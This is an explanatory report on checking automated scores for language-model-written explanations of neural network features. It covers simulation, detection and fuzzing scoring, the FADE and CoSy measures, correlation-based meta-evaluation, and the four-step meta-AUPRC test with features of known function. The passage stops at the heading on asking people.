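# Checking automated scores for explanations of neural network features

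## Features, explanations, scores, and checks on the scores

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal parts of a neural network respond to. One model, the explainer, reads texts that switch a part on and writes a short description of what they share. Another model, the scorer, tries to predict from that description when the part will switch on in other texts. The closer its predictions are to the network's actual behavior, the higher the description's score. Researchers have explained millions of features this way and base decisions on the scores, so it is important to test whether the high-scoring descriptions are the accurate ones. Much of what is known about how to do this comes from machine translation, where researchers have spent about two decades checking automatic quality scores against human judgment.

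### What a feature is

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. A neuron is one unit in a layer and has one activation per token. Ideally, each neuron would stand for something a person could name, but for years the evidence looked discouraging because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

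Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were a way around this. An SAE is a separate network that researchers train on the activations of one layer. It turns the layer's activation vector $x$ into a much longer vector $f$, then tries to rebuild $x$ from it:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training pushes the rebuilt $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ and most entries of $f$ to zero, so the SAE has to describe each activation vector with a few active entries out of a large dictionary. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *DECODE* that typically under 1 percent of entries are active. Researchers hope that each entry then tracks one concept. Their examples in *DECODE* are an entry that is active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and another that is active on misspellings such as "freind"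 and "recieve".

Viewed from the outside, a neuron and an SAE entry both turn text into one number per token. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) therefore treats them together, as functions that turn a network's input into a single number, and the word "feature" can cover both. Researchers are again studying plain neurons in their own right. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons in one open model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled.

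### The loop of explainer and scorer

SAEs typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and according to Kim and colleagues, studies that inspect features by hand often stop at around a hundred. At five minutes a feature, one person would need more than ten working years to inspect all 262,144, and those features cover only one layer of one model.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to write and score explanations for all 307,200 neurons of the older model GPT-2. Most of the explanations scored poorly. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, just over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. The method was also expensive, but the cost fell quickly. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost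 $1,300 with its own pipeline and an open model, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) includes a feature that is easy to follow through the loop. It belongs to an SAE with 131,000 features for Google's model Gemma 2 9B. The team ran 10 million tokens of text through the model and recorded where and how strongly each feature was active. For each feature, they then took 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which it was active, marked the active tokens, and gave the excerpts to the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B.

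The explainer's explanation depended on which excerpts it got. When given the excerpts that activated the feature most strongly, it described the concept of a buffer, something that shields or separates one thing from another, whether in physical barriers, chemistry or computing. When given excerpts from the whole range of activation strengths, it described words for separation in space or time (buffers, zones, cushions), together with "buff", "buffs" and the television show *Buffy*.

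The scorer then tests the explanation. In the simplest method, called detection, it receives the explanation and five shuffled excerpts at a time, and labels each excerpt 1 if it should activate the feature or 0 if it should not. The researchers compare these labels with the recorded activations. In fuzzing, a similar method, the scorer judges whether the right tokens are marked. In simulation, the original method of Bills and colleagues, it predicts an activation for every token. Paulo and colleagues generally used 100 active and 100 inactive excerpts per feature, so random guessing would get about half of them right. The narrow explanation of the buffer feature scored 0.74 on detection and 0.80 on fuzzing, while the odd one scored 0.93 and 0.95.

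That ordering seems right, since an explanation that covers buffers but omits *Buffy* misses part of what the feature does. But the pairing of "buffer" with *Buffy* suggests that spelling may matter to this feature as much as any idea of separation, and neither explanation describes it that way. A score of 0.93 therefore doesn't guarantee that an explanation identifies what the feature responds to.

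The newest work uses the same loop. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A judge model then used the descriptions to distinguish passages where a neuron fires from random text, with 95 percent accuracy.

### What depends on the scores

Researchers use average scores to rank whole SAEs. Paulo and colleagues found a median fuzzing score of 0.76 for the 131,000-feature SAE and 0.73 for a 16,000-feature SAE on the same model, and they reported that SAEs with more features score higher. They compared explainers in the same way, with scores of 0.76 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.75 for both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human. They also suggest using scores as feedback for training explainers. Scores on single features matter too. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Fast,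 Evaluating Slow* that people who want to steer a model or trace a circuit inside it often have to select particular features, and an average over the dictionary doesn't help them choose.

Explanations and their scores are hard to check because, for most features, nobody has a correct explanation to compare with. Training an SAE doesn't provide one, since nobody specifies which concepts it should find. Instead, language models both write and judge the explanations, which Kim and colleagues call a self-referential loop. They add that a low score can mean either that the explainer missed a clear pattern or that the feature has no clear pattern to describe.

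### Reliability, validity and two kinds of faithfulness

A score is reliable if it stays about the same when someone changes an arbitrary choice in the procedure, such as which random excerpts the scorer gets. It is valid if it measures what people take it to measure. A score can be reliable but not valid. For example, a scorer that gave long explanations high marks regardless of their content would produce perfectly repeatable scores that didn't indicate whether the explanations were true. But a score that changes a lot by chance cannot track anything about the feature very well. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore present their experiments as a study of reliability only, and treat reliability as a precondition for any claim of validity.

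Validity also depends on what an explanation is supposed to be faithful to, which is usually the feature's inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues describe the goal as a human-readable approximation of the function from input to activation, so a good explanation separates the inputs that activate the feature strongly from those that do not. This report calls this input faithfulness. An explanation can fall short of it by being too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it covers every case where the feature is active but also many where it is not. The explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" has no false positives, but it is too narrow because it misses "stop" after "won't".

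The other answer is the feature's effects. Causal faithfulness is how well an explanation predicts what changes in the model's behavior when someone changes the feature. An explanation can have either kind of faithfulness without the other. OpenAI's summary gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. The neuron might make the model capitalize the next word, or it might add one to a running count of sentences. The explanation "active on periods" would be equally true in both cases and would get the same score. Paulo and colleagues found the reverse in a feature that makes Gemma produce words related to reputation. That feature has no simple description in terms of inputs, and its detection score is only 0.6.

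Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) turned this difference into separate tests in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Their observational test checks whether a neuron activates on all and only the texts that refer to the concept in the explanation. Their intervention test checks whether the neuron carries that concept's influence on the model's behavior. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, similarly distinguishes describing a feature from showing that the original model uses it. Detection, fuzzing and simulation all work from inputs and activations, so they can be valid only as measures of input faithfulness.

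### Meta-evaluation, by way of translation

Translation researchers faced the same difficulty earlier. Human ratings are slow and expensive, so they wanted automatic metrics, which are programs that score each translation, for example by counting the word sequences it shares with a human translation. To test a metric, they collect translations of the same texts from several systems, have both the metric and people rate every translation, and compare the two sets of ratings. Testing an evaluation method against something more trustworthy is called meta-evaluation.

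The comparison can happen at two levels. At segment level, where a segment is usually a sentence, it shows whether the metric can tell a good translation of one sentence from a bad one. At system level it shows whether the metric's averages put the translation systems in the right order. A metric can do well on systems and badly on sentences, because errors on single sentences partly cancel in an average. Most of the vocabulary carries over to features:

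| Machine translation | Feature explanations |
| --- | --- |
| a source segment | a feature, with its recorded activations |
| a translation of the segment | an explanation of the feature |
| a translation system | an explainer, or an SAE |
| an automatic metric | an automated score |
| human ratings | the reference standard (human judgments or known facts) |
| segment-level agreement | feature-level agreement |
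| system-level agreement | dictionary-level agreement |

The comparison with translation is imperfect in two ways. A bilingual rater can read the whole source sentence, but nobody reads a feature's activations over 10 million tokens, so a human judgment of an explanation rests on a small sample. Also, translation systems all work on the same sentences, and two explainers can describe the same features, but two SAEs have different features with no pairing between them. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore had to compare distributions of scores across SAE designs instead of comparing feature by feature.

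### Correlation

The usual way to compare a column of scores with a column of human ratings is a correlation. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line when one column is plotted against the other. For scores $x_i$ and ratings $y_i$ with means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

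It runs from 1 (a perfect rising line) through 0 (no linear relation) to −1 (a perfect falling line). Rank correlation, in the common version due to Spearman, first replaces each number by its place in the order and then applies the same formula, so only the ordering counts. Here are five invented explanations, with average human ratings on a scale from 1 to 4:

| Explanation | Score | Human rating |
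| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| D | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| E | 0.9 | 4.0 |

The scores and the human ratings give the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. Pearson's correlation is only 0.82, because the ratings jump at E while the scores rise evenly. If the raters had swapped A and B, the rank correlation would fall to 0.9 but Pearson's only to 0.80. Someone who wants to pick the best features cares mostly about the order.

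Pearson's correlation has two uses here that are easy to confuse. Simulation scoring uses it to compare predicted and real activations across tokens for a single feature, and the result is that feature's score. Meta-evaluation uses it to compare scores with reference judgments across many features.

As an example of the second use, Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 explanations fitted the accompanying excerpts. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. In the user study in *C$^{2}$R* (2026), a paper on a way of training SAEs, three annotators instead did the language models' task themselves on 30 features, each making 450 predictions about activations. Their predictions matched those of the scorer, GPT-5-mini, 97.3 percent of the time, but the Pearson correlation between the human-derived and model-derived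 scores was 0.74. The correlation is probably more informative, because the match rate can be high when most excerpts are easy. Even so, it only measures how closely GPT-5-mini does the task the way people do it. If bad explanations can score well on the task, the human-derived and model-derived scores can agree and both be wrong.

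## How automated scores are computed

Whether a bad explanation can get a good score depends on the scorer's task and on the formula that turns its answers into a number. In most procedures, the scorer answers questions about real texts. In others, a model generates new texts or images from the explanation, and researchers check whether these activate the feature.

### Simulation

In simulation, the method of Bills and colleagues, the scorer makes a prediction for each token on a scale from 0 to 10. Because the scorer is a language model, it assigns a probability to each possible number. The released code, *neuron-explainer*, uses the average of that distribution as the prediction. If the scorer assigns 10 percent to 0, 70 percent to 1 and 20 percent to 2, the prediction is 1.1.

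The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and real activations. Suppose a text has eight tokens with real activations (0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0), and the scorer predicts (0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The means are 1.5 and 1.25, so

$$r = \frac{80 - 8(1.5)(1.25)}{\sqrt{(80 - 8(1.5)^2)(100 - 8(1.25)^2)}} = \frac{65}{\sqrt{62 \times 87.5}} \approx 0.88$$

The scorer missed one of the two active tokens and still got 0.88, because the strongest activation dominates the correlation. If it had predicted 10 for the weaker token instead of the stronger one, the score would be 0.34. Predicting 10 for both would give 0.93. Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number leaves the correlation unchanged.

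To score a feature, *neuron-explainer* pools the tokens from many texts and computes one correlation over all of them. Averaging the correlations of the individual texts would give a different result. Suppose the example also included a second eight-token text in which the feature is inactive throughout. If the scorer predicts zero for every token in that text, the pooled score barely changes, to 0.89. If it wrongly predicts 10 for one of those tokens, the pooled score falls to 0.58. An average over texts couldn't include that mistake, because the correlation is undefined for a text with constant activations (the formula divides by zero).

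The score also depends on which texts are used. Most features are active on very few tokens, so a random sample may contain hardly any activity to predict. Researchers therefore often use top-and-random sampling, which mixes the feature's strongest-activating texts with random ones. In their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) give another reason to include the strongest texts. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things has no simple explanation over its whole range, and adding these texts lets researchers test the method as if that problem were already solved. Even with this sampling, neurons in layer 10 of GPT-2 had an average score of only 0.147.

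Paulo and colleagues describe top-and-random sampling as the standard in the literature, and say it reduces variance and takes little compute but introduces bias. The sample heavily overrepresents strong activations and may include hardly any weak ones, which limits what a high score means. OpenAI says a score of 0.8 means that, according to GPT-4, an explanation accounts for most of a neuron's *top-activating* behavior.

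Simulation also favors broad explanations, as EleutherAI points out. Suppose the explanation is "the word 'stop'", but the feature activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The scorer can mark every "stop" and still get a high correlation, because few test items would expose the error. In the texts that activate the feature most strongly, "stop" usually follows one of those words, and random texts seldom contain "stop".

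### Detection and fuzzing

Predicting a number for every token is expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimate that simulating one feature on 100 texts, token by token, takes about 497,000 input tokens, compared with 17,000 for detection. Scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B would cost $18,700 by simulation and $588 by detection. A faster version of simulation makes all the predictions in one pass for about $3,600, but it needs the probabilities of the prompt's own tokens, which the providers of leading closed models did not make available.

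Paulo and colleagues also argue that predicting only whether a feature is active, and not how strongly, loses little information. An SAE feature is zero almost everywhere, so knowing when it is active accounts for most of its variation. They therefore treat an explanation as a classifier that should separate texts that activate the feature from texts that don't.

Their prompts include a sample explanation about American football positions, specifically the tight end. Detection tests whether the explanation picks out the right kind of text, so the scorer should answer 1 for an excerpt about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and 0 for one about month names in *The Lord of the Rings*. Fuzzing tests whether the explanation picks out the right tokens, so the excerpts have marked tokens. The scorer should accept marks on "tight end" but reject marks on "about" and "men" in a sentence on offensive line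 coaches, even though that sentence is about football.

For the active test texts, Paulo and colleagues take ten from each tenth of the feature's activation range, so weak activations count as much as strong ones. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features with their explanations and scores, does the same for fuzzing. It adds 100 inactive texts with random tokens marked, in the same proportion as in the active texts. According to Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page, the score is the balanced accuracy:

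$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{P} + \frac{TN}{N}\right)$$

Here $P$ and $N$ are the numbers of active and inactive texts, and $TP$ and $TN$ are how many of each the scorer gets right. With 100 of each, balanced accuracy equals plain accuracy. The two can differ when active texts are scarce, which is common. On average, about 30 percent of the features in each layer's 131,000-feature SAE were active no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens. Suppose a rare feature has 20 active test texts and 100 inactive ones, and the scorer recognizes 14 of the 20 and rejects 95 of the 100. Balanced accuracy is (0.70 + 0.95)/2 = 0.825. Plain accuracy is higher, at 109/120, or about 0.91, because the inactive texts are easier and outnumber the active ones.

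An explanation can score well on one task and badly on another. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that is active on verbs such as "is" in certain formal sentences. Its explanation, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scores 0.9 on fuzzing because the marked verbs fit it, but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. Nearly every English text contains such a verb, and the explanation doesn't specify which texts activate the feature. Another feature responds to parts of web addresses, and its explanation scores 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. Fuzzing only requires the scorer to check whether the marks are on a web address, while simulation requires it to identify which part of the address activates the feature.

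Across 800 explanations, the rank correlation was 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation and 0.73 between fuzzing and detection, but only 0.44 between detection and simulation. Someone who switches from simulation to detection to save compute will get a rather different ranking of features.

The same team tried methods that rank texts without asking for yes-or-no answers. In embedding scoring, a small model turns the explanation and each text into vectors, and the method ranks texts by how similar their vectors are to the explanation's. In surprisal scoring, a language model reads each text once after the explanation and once after the stand-in "Various unrelated sentences", and the method ranks texts by how much better the model predicts them after the real explanation. Both methods use the AUC as the score, which is the probability that a randomly chosen active text ranks above a randomly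 chosen inactive one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Embedding scoring costs only about $50 per 100,000 features, but its scores had a rank correlation of just 0.28 with simulation scores, and surprisal scores had one of 0.15.

### Scores on newly generated inputs

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) scores explanations of neurons in image models by generating test images. It gives the explanation to an image generator as a prompt, then records the neuron's activations on the generated images and on a control set of natural photographs. One score is the AUC, here the share of generated-control image pairs in which the generated image activates the neuron more. The other, the mean activation difference (MAD), is the average activation on the generated images minus the average on the control images, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

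The method was tested on 50 output neurons of image classifiers, where each neuron stands for a known class such as "coffee mug". In ResNet18, the true class names had an average AUC of 0.98, and randomly chosen class names had an average of 0.47. The average MAD scores were 6.46 and −0.11, respectively. These are easy cases, because training ties each output neuron to one class. The test shows that the method can recognize a correct explanation, but not how well it separates a good explanation of an SAE feature from a slightly worse one.

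SASC, which Atkinson and Feucht describe, applies the same idea to text. A language model writes texts that fit the explanation, and the score is how many standard deviations higher the average activation is on those texts than on unrelated text.

Inputs generated from an explanation test only what the explanation mentions. For example, the feature from the previous section is active on both "buffer" and *Buffy*. Texts written from the explanation "the concept of a buffer" would probably activate it strongly and produce a high score, even though the explanation leaves out *Buffy*. Finding that omission requires natural texts on which the feature is active.

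### The four FADE measures

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) combines generated and natural texts and reports four numbers for each explanation. It samples the natural texts from the highest activations and from lower levels. A language model, usually GPT-4o mini, rates each text 0 if it doesn't express the explanation, 1 if it partly does and 2 if it clearly does. *FADE* discards the texts rated 1, then uses those rated 2 as texts with the concept and those rated 0 as texts without it.

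Clarity works like *CoSy*. The model writes texts from the explanation, and the researchers compare the feature's activations on them with its activations on random natural texts. The score is an absolute Gini coefficient, which is a rescaled AUC:

$$G = |2 \cdot \text{AUC} - 1|$$

An explanation that performs at chance level now scores 0 instead of 0.5. Because of the absolute value, an explanation of what pushes a neuron's activation down can score as high as one of what pushes it up. Puri and colleagues want this because some neurons encode a concept with negative activations.

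Responsiveness applies the same formula to the rated natural texts. Purity is the average precision calculated from those same ratings. To compute it, one sorts the texts from highest to lowest activation and, for each text that has the concept, finds the share of texts up to and including that one that have it. Purity is the average of those shares.

Responsiveness and purity can differ a lot. Suppose 100 rated texts remain and only two express the concept. A text without the concept has the strongest activation, and the two texts with it come next. Each text with the concept outranks 97 of the 98 without it, so responsiveness is 2(97/98) − 1, or 0.98. Purity is the average of 1/2 and 2/3, or 0.58. A single strong activation on something unrelated hardly affects responsiveness but greatly reduces purity. Purity is therefore better for finding features that respond to more than their explanation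 covers.

For example, one feature responds to the idiom "under one's belt" but has the explanation "belt". Texts that a model writes about belts don't activate the feature much, so the clarity score is low. The responsiveness and purity scores are high because the natural texts that activate the feature mention a belt.

Discarding the 1s removes many of the hard cases. In a comparison of raters, GPT-4o gave 243,233 texts a 0, 24,766 a 1 and 19,716 a 2. More than half of the texts in which it found any trace of the concept would therefore drop out of the calculation.

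The fourth measure, faithfulness, is about effects. The researchers multiply the feature's activation by several factors while the model continues a text, and the rater judges what share of the continuations express the concept. If $R_0$ is the share with the feature set to zero and $R_{\max}$ is the share with the most effective factor, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

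If the share rises from 0.10 to 0.40, the score is 0.30/0.90, or 0.33. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which reuses the four measures, drops the 1s from these continuations as well.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) scores effects another way. A judge model gets the explanation and three sets of texts, one produced by amplifying the feature and two by amplifying random features, and has to pick the set that came from the feature. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. Bills and colleagues proposed ablation scoring, which replaces a neuron's activations with the scorer's predictions and measures how much the model's output changes, compared with replacing them with the neuron's average. This took too much compute for routine use, so they mostly relied on the correlation.

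### One scheme for the procedures

Oikarinen and colleagues show that nearly all input-based scores have the same structure, which they call *NeuronEval*. Each score compares two vectors with one entry per input. The activation vector $a_k$ holds the activations of feature $k$, and the concept vector $c_t$ holds how far the explanation $t$ applies to each input. Four choices define a scoring procedure: the formula that compares the vectors, the source of the concept labels, the granularity (such as whole texts or tokens), and the probing data, meaning the inputs. They add that the probing data should not overlap with the data the explainer used, since an explanation could otherwise score well by fitting the examples it was based on.

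They placed 19 earlier studies in the scheme. The procedures above fit into it as follows:

| Procedure | Source of concept labels | Granularity | Probing data | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | scorer's predicted activations | token | top-and-random texts | Pearson correlation |
| Detection | scorer's yes-or-no answers | whole text | active texts of all strengths, inactive texts | accuracy |
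| Fuzzing | scorer's answers about marks | marked tokens | as for detection, with marks | accuracy or balanced accuracy |
| FADE responsiveness | a model's ratings | whole text | natural texts at several activation levels | Gini coefficient |
| FADE purity | a model's ratings | whole text | as for responsiveness | average precision |
| FADE clarity | the prompt behind each text | whole text | generated texts, random natural texts | Gini coefficient |
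| CoSy | the prompt behind each image | whole image | generated images, control images | AUC or MAD |

Fuzzing fits the scheme least well, because the scorer judges whether existing marks on the tokens are correct instead of labeling the tokens itself. Faithfulness and the other scores based on effects are outside the scheme.

The scheme is useful because it reveals what familiar checks leave out. A common one is to show people a feature's strongest-activating inputs and ask whether the explanation fits them. If $B$ turns each list into zeros and ones, the result is

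$$\frac{B(a_k) \cdot B(c_t)}{\lVert B(a_k) \rVert_1}$$

An explanation's recall is the fraction of active inputs that contain its concept. Recall depends only on active inputs, so an explanation as broad as "text" would get a perfect score. Precision is the fraction of inputs containing the concept that are active. Oikarinen and colleagues tested which formulas can tell a correct explanation from one that is too broad or too narrow, and found that many common ones cannot.

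Papers differ in which measure they call "precision" and which they call "recall". Oikarinen and colleagues treat the explanation as a prediction and the activations as the truth. Puri and colleagues do the reverse, treating the activations as predictions of whether the concept is present. The "precision" in FADE's purity is therefore what *NeuronEval* calls recall. *NeuronEval* lists CoSy's AUC as "inverse AUC" for the same reason.

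### The same name for different formulas

Many papers report an "interpretability score" without much detail, and the formula varies between them. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight measures for comparing SAEs, uses a form of detection. The same language model writes the explanation and scores it. The test set has 14 texts: ten random ones, two of those that activate the feature most strongly, and two from a sample weighted towards stronger activations. The score is the model's accuracy on these texts.

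A September 2026 score called InterpScore also starts from yes-or-no answers about whole texts. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, test each explanation on four active and four inactive texts of 128 tokens. They take the harmonic mean of the share of active texts the judge matches, $r^+$, and the share of inactive texts it rejects, $r^-$:

$$I = \frac{2r^+r^-}{r^+ + r^-}$$

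If both shares are zero, $I$ is zero. The overall score is the average of $I$ over 1,000 features, multiplied by 100. $I$ resembles the F1 score, which is also a harmonic mean, but F1 combines recall with precision, while $I$ combines recall with the share of inactive texts rejected.

The choice of formula can change which explanation wins. Here are four invented sets of answers on a test with SAEBench's mix of four active and ten inactive texts:

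| Active texts recognized | Inactive texts rejected | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Harmonic mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 of 4 | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 of 4 | 10 of 10 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 4 of 4 | 5 of 10 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0 of 4 | 10 of 10 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The second row is typical of an explanation that is too narrow, and the third of one that is too broad. The two score equally on balanced accuracy and the harmonic mean, but the narrow one scores much higher on accuracy because most of the texts are inactive. Even the last row, where the scorer recognized no active text, has higher accuracy than the third.

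Papers also use different names for the same formula. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use SAEBench's score in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* and call it "average precision", but their formula is for accuracy. FADE uses actual average precision for purity.

"Detection" can also mean different things. Van der Ben and colleagues compute it as an AUC, comparing a feature's strongest-activating texts with random ones. When a scorer answers only 0 or 1 and ties count as half, the AUC equals balanced accuracy, so the formula matters less than the choice of texts. Van der Ben and colleagues take all their active texts from the top of the activation range, while Paulo and colleagues sample from each tenth of the range, so identical detection scores from these papers would not mean the same thing.

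### What one number mixes together

Even when the formula is fixed, a score depends on the feature, the explanation, the scorer's skill and the test items, and their effects can't be separated from a single score. Paulo and colleagues' results give some idea of how much each can matter.

Paulo and colleagues scored two explanations for a feature that is active in descriptions of food. One, based on the texts that activated the feature most strongly, described food, eating and leftovers, and scored 0.89 on detection. The other, based on texts from the feature's whole range of activation, vaguely described prepositions, articles and words for possession. It scored 0.54, barely above the median of 0.51 for random explanations. Anyone who saw only the 0.54 might conclude that the feature has no clear meaning. For the buffer feature, the explanation based on the whole range scored higher. Paulo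 and colleagues note that a test using only the strongest texts would not reveal the weakness of explanations based on those texts.

The scorer's ability matters more in some tasks than in others. For the same explanations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced higher simulation scores on average than Llama 3.1 70B, but the two models' detection and fuzzing scores had similar distributions. Very small models can fail at even the simpler tasks. Puri and colleagues compared other models' ratings with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o mini agreed on 79 percent of the texts that GPT-4o had rated as clearly expressing the concept, and Llama 3.2 1B agreed on 21 percent. Only 9 percent of Llama 3.2 1B's answers were valid.

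A feature can also be scored without an explanation. In the intruder task of *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), a person or a language model has to find the one text among five that doesn't belong with the others, so guessing succeeds 20 percent of the time. About a third of the features scored above 80 percent, and one in seven scored below 30 percent. Accuracy was lower on texts with weaker activations, so the score still depends on which texts are used. But if a feature scores well on this task and badly on detection, it probably has a recognizable pattern, and the low detection score is more likely due to the explanation or to how the scorer used it.

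## What the scores can be checked against

Checking an automated score requires a reference standard. Part of that standard can be measured directly, because anyone who can run the model can record exactly how strongly a feature responds to a text. Whether a competent reader would say the text fits the explanation is less certain. To judge this, researchers can use features whose function someone set in advance, human judgments, or other automated scores. They can also intervene on the model, but that tests a different property, causal faithfulness.

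### Features with a known function

For the output neurons of image classifiers, which Kopf and colleagues used to test CoSy, the correct explanation is the name of the neuron's class. Oikarinen and colleagues used such neurons to compare scoring formulas. Their test, meta-AUPRC, has four steps:

1. Take a set of neurons with known functions, and a set of explanations that includes the correct one for each neuron.
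2. Score every neuron with every explanation. For a classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photo collection, this gives a million pairs, of which 1,000 are correct.
3. Sort all the pairs by score in a single list.
4. Compute the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for picking out the correct pairs. This is essentially the average precision that FADE uses for purity.

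A formula gets 1 if every correct pair outranks every incorrect one, and random scores get close to 0.

Because all the neurons share one list, a formula can score the correct explanation higher than the wrong one for every neuron and still lose points. Suppose one neuron's correct explanation scores 0.9 and its wrong one 0.6, while another neuron's correct explanation scores 0.5 and its wrong one 0.1. In the joint list, the first neuron's wrong explanation comes before the second neuron's correct one, so the result is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. This strictness suits people who use scores to select features from a dictionary, since they also compare scores across features.

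The test covered both image classifiers and the output neurons of GPT-2, each of which stands for one token. The caption of the main results says that the averages cover eight settings, but the appendix lists ten, and the published averages match all ten. Here are some of the formulas, with the average and four of the settings:

| Formula | Average of 10 | ImageNet classes | Classes and superclasses | The same, labels from a model | GPT-2 small |
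| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pearson correlation | 0.877 | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.703 | 0.992 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.904 | 0.695 | 0.991 |
| AUPRC | 0.841 | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.751 | 0.988 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.798 | 0.999 | 0.746 | 0.616 | 0.984 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 0.661 | 0.999 | 0.437 | 0.491 | 0.671 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.085 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.014 |

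(AUPRC appears twice because it is one of the formulas under test as well as the yardstick.)

Spearman correlation fails in every case because nearly all inputs lack the concept and barely activate the neuron, so their arbitrary order dominates the ranks. Cosine similarity is Pearson's correlation without subtracting the means, which explains why their results are so close. Unlike Pearson's correlation, cosine similarity has the weakness that adding a constant to a neuron's activations changes the score.

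The averages include some very easy settings. With plain ImageNet classes, 14 of the 17 formulas scored above 0.99, which left little difference between them. The scores differed more when Oikarinen and colleagues added 400 superclasses, broader categories that each contain several classes. Some of the wrong explanations were then nearly right, and the score for correlation with top-and-random sampling fell from 0.999 to 0.437. Their version of that sampling takes 25 inputs from the top 0.2 percent of activations and 25 at random, so few of the inputs can distinguish a class from a slightly larger category.

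The results also depend on where the labels come from. In most settings, the dataset already records which images show which class, so nobody has to read the explanation. These settings test the formula but not whether a language model applies explanations properly. In others, the labels came from SigLIP, a model that rates how well a text fits an image. With superclasses included, using SigLIP labels lowered Pearson's correlation from 0.940 to 0.703. In three SigLIP settings, on classifiers for ImageNet and for photos of places, AUPRC ranked first and correlation second. Automated scoring always relies on an imperfect labeler like SigLIP, so correlation's overall lead is not a strong reason to prefer it to AUPRC.

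Even a neuron's "known" function is only what someone trained it to do. Two settings used units trained to detect attributes of birds, such as wing color. Units inside a model built around these attributes were 97 percent accurate, and correlation reached 0.888. Linear probes (simple classifiers trained on another model's activations) were 90 percent accurate, and correlation reached only 0.468. A likely reason is that some probes don't track their attribute well. A good formula should give the official explanation of such a probe a low score, because that explanation is not very faithful.

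The ranking of the formulas might carry over to hidden features, at least where one formula wins by a lot, but the values near 1 probably won't. Hidden features aren't trained to match a named class, they may respond to several things, and an explainer's mistakes tend to be near misses, like the buffer explanation that omits *Buffy*. The superclass settings resemble this most closely, and the formulas' results diverged there. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested ordinary hidden neurons, but they had to define the "correct" explanation as the class label that overlapped most with the neuron's strongest activations. Because an overlap formula chose that label, it can't serve as an independent check on formulas.

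Researchers can also build the features themselves. FIND, a benchmark by Schwettmann and colleagues (2023), contains functions on numbers and text that resemble parts of trained networks, and descriptions of what they do. Each function's rule is known exactly, including its exceptions. When Schwettmann and colleagues tested explainers on the benchmark, language models tended to describe a function's overall behavior and miss local details. Researchers could use the same functions to test a scorer by removing an exception from the true description and checking whether the score falls. But the designers decide how common exceptions are, so a success rate on constructed functions doesn't predict the rate on real features.

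Scoring explanations by how closely their wording matches the known descriptions would be a mistake. Oikarinen and colleagues object that this assumes each feature has a single correct description. A feature that responds to several things, or to a visual pattern with no name, does not have one.

### Asking people

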